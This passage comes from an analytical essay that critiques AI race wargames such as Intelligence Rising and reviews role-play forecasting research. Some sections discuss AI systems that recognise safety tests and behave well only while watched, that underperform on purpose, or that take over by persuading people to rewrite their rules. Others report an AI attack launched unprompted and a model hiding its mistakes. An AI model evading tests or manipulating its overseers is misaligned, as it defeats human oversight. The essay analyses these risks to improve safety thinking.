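The labs' own reports from late 2026 conflict. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that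 this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab credited its latest above-trend result to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

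These statements can be reconciled. Suppose AI did 46 percent of a researcher's work instantly and perfectly. The other 54 percent would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.9 times as fast. If tasks of this kind made up only half the researcher's work, research would go 1.3 times as fast, and checking the AI's failures would reduce that gain. Reaching the 50-fold pace of *AI 2027* would require AI to eliminate 98 percent of the time research takes. A lab can therefore hand a lot of work to AI while its overall progress stays close to trend, especially if each advance is harder than the last. Kavukcuoglu may also be right that Google would have progressed more slowly without AI's help.

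The evidence so far therefore supports the assumption in Intelligence Rising better than the one in the AI Futures Project exercise. However, OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which is a reason not to rule out the faster pace. Experts already disagreed about this before these reports. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at the Georgetown University research centre, describes some observers who expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

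Fixing the pace also prevents players from reacting to evidence about it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when OpenAI published an earlier account of this acceleration in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. A facilitator could set the pace at random before each session and let teams spend resources to measure it. Some teams might slow down in response, and others might hurry.

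### What the safety roll leaves out

At the safety check in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator sets the odds of a dice roll based on everything a team has done for safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make a good case for using chance by citing Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose individual decisions probably prevented nuclear conflict during the Cold War. Nobody could have planned for either man to be on duty, and rolling a die gives players some sense of how much can depend on such luck.

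They also write that in almost every race they saw, humanity's survival depended on a dice roll, which they think everyone should find unacceptable. But the rules require that roll no matter how careful the players have been, so we can't learn from the games whether the safety of advanced AI will really be a gamble when it is deployed.

The odds also don't show how a team made its system safe. In an invented example, half of all new systems have a dangerous flaw. One team's safety research reduces this to one in six. A second team does no such research but has a test that catches 80 percent of flawed systems and never rejects a sound one. Of every 100 systems it tests, 50 sound ones and 10 flawed ones pass, so one in six that pass is flawed, and both teams would roll with the same odds.

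Now suppose the AI can recognise a test and behaves well until it ends, so the test catches only 20 percent of flawed systems. Then 40 flawed systems pass as well as the 50 sound ones, and the second team's risk rises to 44 percent, while the first team's stays at one in six. A player who sees only the odds has no reason to ask which kind of safety the team has chosen.

Developers have to consider whether a model may notice a test and behave differently in it, or hide what it can do by performing badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on this, "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The report also covers safeguards that work after release, such as monitoring, action against users' accounts and limits on access. Intelligence Rising has no comparable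 safeguards after the final roll. That is reasonable for a system too powerful for anyone to switch off, but the roll should not settle the outcome for a weaker one.

When several teams deploy, each rolls separately, which treats their flaws as unrelated. But rival labs use similar training methods and may well make the same mistake. In the extreme case, three systems that each have a five-in-six chance of being safe would all be safe or all be unsafe, and the chance of a good ending would be 83 percent instead of 58. Separate rolls therefore probably exaggerate the danger of a tie.

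### Who plays the AI?

Intelligence Rising defines AGI as a system with its own goals, but nobody plays it. Every lie, theft and attack before the final roll comes from a human team, so players may easily conclude that the AI becomes dangerous only when someone deploys it.

Players learn something quite different from the AI Futures Project exercise, because one of them acts on goals assigned to the AI at random. In the "Optimal China" session, the AIs won largely through persuasion. One player concluded that AIs could effectively take over this way early in the game, when they were very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Beyond a certain level of capability, everyone with any influence needed an AI adviser to keep up. The AIs then used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

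Persuasion can also make a fairly safe AI dangerous. An AI might have bad goals but still obey its developer's written rules and accept correction. If it can influence the people who write those rules, they may gradually rewrite them to match its goals, which would let it pursue those goals without breaking a rule.

The American labs' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrantly harmful actions, which these AIs would not have taken, since they sought power within ethical limits. The same player knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because it is hard to create realistic situations for observing them. In Intelligence Rising, a failure like this could appear only as a bad roll, and the players would not learn which test the lab should have run.

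The session is limited as evidence about persuasion, though, because a person playing an AI can't be more persuasive than a person. The other players or the facilitator have to assume that the AI's arguments work, so the AIs' success depends partly on what people at the table already believe about AI. The player who drew these lessons doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive, but still thought developers should guard against it.

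The session also raised the question of how many AIs there are. The AIs' goal was to follow rules based on the ones OpenAI has published for its models. They put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, second. It therefore mattered during a power struggle inside an American lab who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. AIs with different prompts often came into conflict.

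One reader of an account of the game thought the game still had too few AIs. The reader expects future AIs to get most of their goals from their prompts, so there could be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals. Another participant replied that nearly all the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same prompt and worked together. These AIs made up 20 percent of the world's AI population at first and a little over half at one point. A handful of players can reasonably represent a world like that.

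The reply is convincing about who holds power, but less so about whether a bloc stays united. If one prompt directs half the world's AIs, whoever rewrites it can change all their goals. A facilitator who gives the bloc to a single player may overlook that its members could split over the new instructions.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 without anyone telling them to, which is a good reason to include AI as an actor before the final turn. The attack isn't evidence either way about whether AIs could gain power by persuading people.

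### Budgets without customers

A company in Intelligence Rising earns budget from its products and can spend it on research, but it has no debts to repay, and no customer can cancel a contract because a product is unreliable.

The game's budget is a fair simplification in some ways, because a lab with more money can clearly do more research, much as it can in the game. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. However, the game largely omits why a lab has the money.

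Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, describes the industry's trillion-dollar spending as a bet on AI that improves itself. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Sekhon admits that current revenue can't justify the spending and warns of a possible "air pocket". If he is right, the labs are racing partly because only a breakthrough could repay what they have already spent.

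Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and spends $10 billion running its services and another $15 billion on research (again, invented figures), so it needs $15 billion a year from investors. If it stops the research, it breaks even for as long as its customers stay. Even if it lost a fifth of its revenue and saved nothing on running costs, it would need only $2 billion a year, so a pause would be cheap to finance. The pressure against a pause comes from investors who paid for a breakthrough and from the fear that customers will keep leaving. Players who see only one budget figure would have trouble working out any of this.

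They also leave out some commercial reasons to be careful. A business that uses an AI agent wants to know what the agent has done, so a lab can lose sales if its model hides mistakes. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped in September, was less honest about this than its predecessor. The game probably exaggerates how much companies would neglect problems that customers notice. It may be more realistic about a hidden goal that no customer would discover until it was too late.

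Revenue can also arrive more slowly than the game suggests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect a lag before current AI capabilities spread through the whole economy, and note that today's spreadsheet took decades of engineering. They included Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they implicitly assumed the partnership would last. The game puts both companies on one team, so it can't show them falling out over money.

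A written scenario can show what happens when money runs short. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations. Companies run out of good training data, and their models learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering tasks. Investors lose interest. At the start of 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the result is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and many start-ups fold. In the other, the run succeeds, investors return and rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers to learn how it was done. The race restarts because of a technical result that no government chose. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a failed research roll doesn't cause investors to abandon the whole industry.

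### Is there a decisive prize?

The biggest assumption is that whoever builds the most powerful AI first gains a decisive advantage. Intelligence Rising makes this a rule by declaring a winner when a team safely deploys RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues claim more cautiously in their analysis that RTAI is likely to provide such an advantage or that states are likely to think it does.

Players often objected to scenarios in which one company became rich enough to control everyone else's future. The facilitators wonder whether this was a realistic judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and mention the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. That precedent shows that a company can become extremely powerful, but not that being first with a technology is enough to make it so.

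The same assumption has shaped American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. Officials applied these ideas to the rivalry with China and concluded that the United States had to keep China from building AGI first, mainly by restricting its access to chips. Officials who play an AI race game may find its premises natural because they already use them in their work.

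Critics question nearly every step. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long.

Turning a marginally better model into a fleet of drones takes minerals, factories, energy and trained crews. The United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices.

China may not be in the race that the games describe. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. The scoring in Intelligence Rising gives Chinese teams some credit for power and budget, but the technology tree still leads them towards radically transformative AI (RTAI).

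CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, and proposes five mechanisms through which either country might gain or lose power. RAND uses a related term, "decisive economic advantage", for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing instead of fading like an ordinary head start. Both treat what winning the race brings as a question to investigate. A game could do the same by continuing for several turns after the technical race is won, with the winner having to build factories and keep allies while its rivals catch up.

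Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the case for racing made by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which would be about seven months using Epoch AI's average gap. But Amodei also warns that AI may escape human control, and Bauschard objects that his argument about China treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state that owns them. The AI Futures Project exercise avoids this contradiction because a country can finish first and still lose to its own AI.

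Other critics think talk of a race is itself dangerous. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, citing Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), warn that powerful actors will be tempted to see AI as a race and neglect the threats they share. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the winner-takes-all view raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan. A game that teaches officials to think this way could add to the danger its designers want to prevent.

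The best defence of the games is that people who believe in a race act as if there is one. Predd and colleagues saw this in RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. On this view, the games are useful for studying how believers behave even if the belief is false, but designers then have to let players disagree about it.

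A typical bad ending of Intelligence Rising shows how much the belief matters. Alphabet is about to deploy RTAI, and China and Tencent are deciding whether to launch a cyberattack to stop it. In the earlier example, the leader had a 95 percent chance of finishing first, and an attack halved that chance but lowered the attacker's payoff by 4. With those numbers, China would attack if coming second lowered its payoff by 10.

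Now suppose that China loses 10 by coming second only if Alphabet's advantage lasts, and 2 if it is temporary. China should attack only if it is more than about 80 percent sure that the advantage will last. If it is less sure, it keeps working on its own system, and the game may end with two deployments some months apart instead of a war. Alphabet's system could still fail its safety check. Because China acts on its estimate, it will attack if it is 90 percent sure, even if the advantage would have faded within a year, and hold back if it is 50 percent sure, even if the advantage would have been permanent.

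## How far can the results be trusted?

Most of what is known about how people play Intelligence Rising comes from three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present their findings as recurring patterns in the facilitators' experience. Record forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. For the other 26, the facilitators relied largely on memory, sometimes of games run about four years earlier.

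Relying on memory weakens some findings more than others. A facilitator who had offered dozens of teams a delay would probably remember a team that accepted it for the sake of safety. It is much harder to judge from memory whether military build-ups caused less trouble than cyber programmes, because that requires comparing many games, including the dull ones. Even exact counts would leave a lot of uncertainty. If China had invaded Taiwan in 6 of the 17 recorded games, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 62 percent.

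That range assumes that the games are independent, but a facilitator who expects Beijing to invade may nudge several games in that direction. If three facilitators each ran a third of the 43 games, and a fifth of the variation between games came from who ran them, the games would be about as informative as 12 games run by 12 different facilitators.

Avin and colleagues knew that results in their early free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to correct for this by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy. This reduces factual mistakes, but it also draws every facilitator towards the opinions of researchers who worry about AI races. Players can object in the debrief, which is a better check. But most players came from Europe and North America, and many from AI safety circles, so they probably shared many of the facilitators' assumptions.

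The games also have no comparison group, so they can't show that rivalry causes players to neglect safety. A designer could run the same game with one company and no competitors. If players still put all their talent into capability, the cause would have to be something else, such as the excitement of reaching the end of the technology tree.

These weaknesses are common in wargaming. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) write that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are the norm, even among games described as analytic. They also write that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. A real government can leave a problem alone for two years, but someone playing a president for an afternoon will want to do something. AI race games may therefore exaggerate how often states attack each other and how often they propose treaties.

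### Who is playing "China"?

The facilitators found that players had trouble portraying Chinese leaders, and that even Americans had trouble switching to a president from the other party.

Taking a role changes how people think. Green (2002) describes an experiment in which people given identical numbers made different forecasts depending on whether they played a cost analyst or a sales analyst. In another, people playing lawyers for opposite sides disagreed about what a fair judgment would be. But it is easy to work out what a sales analyst or a lawyer wants. Players who don't know what a Chinese president wants have to guess from whatever they have read or heard.

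This seriously weakens the claim that China behaves more cautiously than American companies. The Chinese teams' caution could come from the players' ideas about China, or from rules under which the Chinese government faces no elections and can control its company more easily. The players could also be right about Chinese leaders. Adding more groups of similar players to the original 43 wouldn't show which explanation is correct, because they could all share the same mistaken idea.

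Designers could separate the first two explanations by keeping the rules and disguising the countries. If the players of an unnamed "Country B" were just as careful, the rules would probably be the cause. If their caution disappeared, it probably came from what players believe about China. To learn whether those beliefs are correct, the designers would need players who know the Chinese government well and a way to check their choices against real decisions.

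The finding that games tend to go badly after a Republican replaces a Democrat has the same weakness. The safer conclusion is that agreements suffer when the other teams can't predict what an American president will do.

### How well does role-play predict decisions?

When New Zealand broke up its state electricity monopoly in the 1990s, Contact Energy had its executives role-play the managers of competing generating companies. The result was so different from what they expected that they ignored it. A manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future", and that ignoring it had been costly. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tells this story before testing role-playing properly, since companies have less reason to talk about role-plays that misled them.

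Kesten Green used six real conflicts that had already ended, including a nurses' strike and a dispute over American football players' pay. The conflicts were obscure or disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The role-players, mostly students, each received one role and a description of the conflict. Each group then acted out the conflict, often for about an hour, and matched its decision to one on a fixed list. Other participants read the same descriptions and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, 21 of whom sent predictions.

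On average, 64 percent of the role-play groups chose the decision that was actually made. The game theorists were right 37 percent of the time and people using their own judgement 28 percent, compared with 27 percent for guessing. Most of the game theorists' advantage came from a single case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a drug and nobody played the consumers. Without that case, the game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, hardly more often than people using their own judgement.

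Some commentators suggested that game theory might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green therefore added three more and left out the drug company. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, reports these percentages of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Guessing | Novices' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
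| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment at a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
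| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256. Before seeing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts typically expected the game theorists to score 50 percent and the role-players 40 percent.

Merely imagining the other side's point of view doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. *Role Thinking*, by Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, tested this common advice on nine conflicts. Students at a naval postgraduate school, whom the study counted as experts, were right 31 percent of the time and second-year university students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. Expertise alone doesn't help much either. In *Value of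 expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found both little better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate.

Avin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that role-play can forecast better than unaided judgement in some situations. They think one person can't work out how several people with different goals will respond to one another. The Contact Energy executives learned something by bargaining and competing that they hadn't been able to predict by thinking.

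### What critics say about the experiments

A commentator named Bolton argued that nobody can design a good role-play without game theory, according to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). This seems too strong, since Green wrote the description of the steel company from a television documentary, and Armstrong wrote others from press reports and a book of marketing cases. But somebody still had to decide which people and facts mattered.

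In at least some cases, the person who wrote the description of a conflict already knew how it had ended, and may have included details that seem important only in hindsight. All the forecasters worked from essentially the same descriptions, so this doesn't explain why role-play did better than the other methods. But hindsight in the descriptions could still make the 62 percent figure too optimistic for a conflict whose outcome nobody knows yet.

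The comparison also wasn't entirely even. Role-players often had an hour and a group to work with, while half the students who judged the conflicts in their own time took 25 minutes or less. The game theorists were unpaid volunteers, and a few who declined to take part said that the problems didn't suit game theory or lacked the necessary information. More effort might not have improved the game theorists' forecasts, though, since those who spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast were right 34 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those who spent longer.

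Independent replication would help, because 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study came from earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong praises the study and notes that role-play had half the error rate of unaided judgement, but he helped to develop the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

### Does this apply to an AI race?

A role-play of the dispute over the Euphrates offers some reassurance that people can portray governments they have no experience of running. In 1975, Syria had dammed the river, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both were preparing for war. When university students played the two military dictatorships, nine out of ten groups reached the same decision as the real governments. But the students didn't know which countries they were playing, whereas players of Intelligence Rising know that they are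 playing China. The students therefore had to respond to the situation instead of relying on what they thought of Iraq.

Green's role-players also had to make only one decision, with three to six options. An Intelligence Rising session involves many decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. If a role-play group has a 62 percent chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, it has only a 9 percent chance of getting all five right, though that is about 50 times the chance from guessing with 28 percent accuracy per decision. Role-play is therefore more useful for predicting how a rival will respond to an export ban than for predicting how the race will end.

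Green's method forecasts decisions, so even perfect role-players couldn't predict whether a new AI system will be safe, how quickly AI will improve, or whether stolen weights are enough to catch up. In an old pay dispute, the technology and the law are known, and only people's choices are uncertain. The designers of an AI race game also have to guess how the technology will develop, and the players' choices depend on that guess. A player may respond to an AI that can take over the world within months just as a real president would, but such an AI may never exist.

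Repetition also matters, because it allows forecasts to be combined. When Green combined the role-play forecasts for each conflict, the combined forecast was right for seven of the eight conflicts. This requires several groups to play the same situation, and the 2005 data had an average of 13 groups for each. Intelligence Rising rarely repeats a situation. RAND does, but has nobody play the rival.

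A designer could combine the two by taking one moment from the endgame, such as China's choice between attacking Alphabet and waiting, and giving it to a dozen groups with players on both sides. A designer could also test the method on events from 2026 by having groups act out a disguised version of the choices that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in August, without telling them that one company slowed down and the other didn't. If most groups matched both companies' decisions, that would be much better evidence for the games than another session ending in 2035.

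### A scenario that feeds its own exercises

The AI Futures Project lists more than a dozen tabletop exercises, involving hundreds of people, among the influences on *AI 2027*. Elsewhere it puts the number of exercises at about 25. The scenario now also shapes the project's exercise, which starts from a point in *AI 2027*. Adler explains that AI in the exercise improves at the speed the scenario forecasts.

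Suppose players in an early exercise often stole the leading company's model, which encouraged the authors to include a theft in the scenario. New players then start with the model already stolen. If they go on to sabotage each other's data centres, the session isn't independent confirmation that the scenario is realistic, because the first group's choices helped put them in that position. Some players have presumably also read *AI 2027* and know what their characters do in it.

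The exercise takes the speed of AI progress as given, so no number of sessions can show that the assumed speed is wrong. That assumption comes at least partly from the project's own forecasting research, for which a group called FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts. Real events and outside critics can show that it is wrong. The project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. These offers are a better safeguard against circular reasoning than more exercises would be.

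If games by different designers produced the same result, that would show the result doesn't depend on one facilitator or one set of rules. For example, theft and cyberattacks are common in Intelligence Rising, where teams roll dice for them, and cyberattacks occur in every session of the AI Futures Project exercise, which has few written rules. So the pattern in Intelligence Rising probably isn't just the result of rules that make hacking too rewarding.

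But the teams are connected. The reviewers whom the AI Futures Project thanks for their work on *AI 2027* include Adler, Matt Chessen, who co-wrote RAND's reports on its exercises, and Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Reviewing a draft doesn't mean agreeing with it, and people in a small field normally read one another's work. Still, the teams may have picked up the same assumptions.

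Shared assumptions can greatly weaken the evidence from games that agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks real states are equally likely to sabotage a leader or leave it alone, and that a game has an 80 percent chance of producing sabotage if real states would do it and a 40 percent chance if they wouldn't. After three independent games with sabotage, that person should be 89 percent sure that real states would do it. If the three games share the same assumptions and so always agree, the figure is only 67 percent, the same as after one game. Agreement would be more convincing between designers who expected different results, or between players in Washington and players in Beijing.

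### Do players learn anything?

A game can be a poor forecast and still teach its players something. Avin and colleagues reported that most players wanted to play again and that many wanted to read more about the organisations, roles and strategies involved. The AI Futures Project says its exercise has helped its own thinking and that many participants have also found it helpful. These reports are encouraging, but people can enjoy an exercise without learning much from it, and they can come away more confident in something false.

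No published study seems to measure what players of either game believed or did before and after playing. Researchers could ask officials how they would respond to a theft of model weights, have half of them play and the other half spend the same four hours reading, and ask again six months later. The results could also help designers decide how long a game should be. One person who had played both an AI Futures Project exercise and a 90-minute game thought the short one had taught roughly as much. The same player wished the games could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of depending on a game master's quick decisions.

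### Can AI models supply the missing repetitions?

Language models could play the same situation thousands of times, in principle with only one detail changed. In one open-source simulation from 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model already play out the AI race, each as the company that made it, and a panel of models judges the results. In each one-year turn, a company can take up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying compute, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor's influence. The designers ran dozens of three-year games, far more than a human team could easily manage.

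In the simulation, the models scored higher on overall prosperity when they could message one another. This is weak evidence for early talks between rivals, because the models were always truthful about their actions, whereas in Intelligence Rising secrecy and broken promises are among the main obstacles to a deal. The models also had no option to do safety research, steal, sign a treaty or pause, so even repeated runs can't show whether they would cut safety corners in a race.

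The judges are another problem. The panel consists of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so DeepSeek is the only company without a related model among the judges. Claude consistently improved its score the most. Favouritism can't fully explain this, because GPT and Gemini had related judges too, but a fairer test would use judges unrelated to any player. Earlier models on the panel made mistakes in the arithmetic needed to enforce the game's resource limits, but newer ones did not. Newer models also did better as players.

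The models' behaviour depends heavily on what the designers ask them to achieve. When the scoring in this simulation gave more weight to resources, the models bought compute and invested. When it gave more weight to good behaviour, they communicated more honestly and held back in the race for compute.

League and Dawson saw an even sharper change in a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again, without demonstrations, after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

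In nuclear crisis games that Kenneth Payne published in 2026, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. Other researchers have blamed such results on training texts that contain too much about coercion and too little about backing down. League and Dawson instead suspect the goals set by the game, but they ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting players invent their moves rather than choose from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

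The designer of an AI race game could therefore get either a peaceful or a violent race from the same model by changing one sentence of its instructions. The slides for Intelligence Rising give each team its own ways to win but no shared victory. If models played under those instructions and attacked one another, we couldn't conclude that they were naturally aggressive, let alone that governments are. Human players may react to a stated goal too, so a useful experiment would give people and models the same instructions and then change the goal for both.

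Without that comparison, thousands of runs could show precisely what models do without showing what people would do. If models make some choice 62 percent of the time, an estimate from ten runs will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and one from 1,000 runs by about 1.5. But if models make the choice 30 points more often than people do, even a million runs will overestimate how often people would make it by 30 points. The National Security Institute's Taiwan exercise put a human committee and a GPT-4 committee through the same crisis, which is the right kind of comparison, but one committee of each can't show how far models and people usually differ.

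Human behaviour may not always be the right standard. League and Dawson want AI systems in wargames because they expect such systems to inform more and more national security decisions. A lab deciding whether to deploy a new system may well ask its existing models for advice. A game in which a model advises and people decide could be more realistic than one with an all-human or all-model team.

Researchers could use Green's conflicts to test whether models can substitute for human players. Groups of models could act out the conflicts, and researchers could check whether the groups' decisions match the real ones more closely than a single model's predictions do. However, the models' training data may include accounts of the conflicts, and perhaps Green's papers too. The test would need disputes that ended after the models' training cutoff, with human groups playing the same disputes for comparison.
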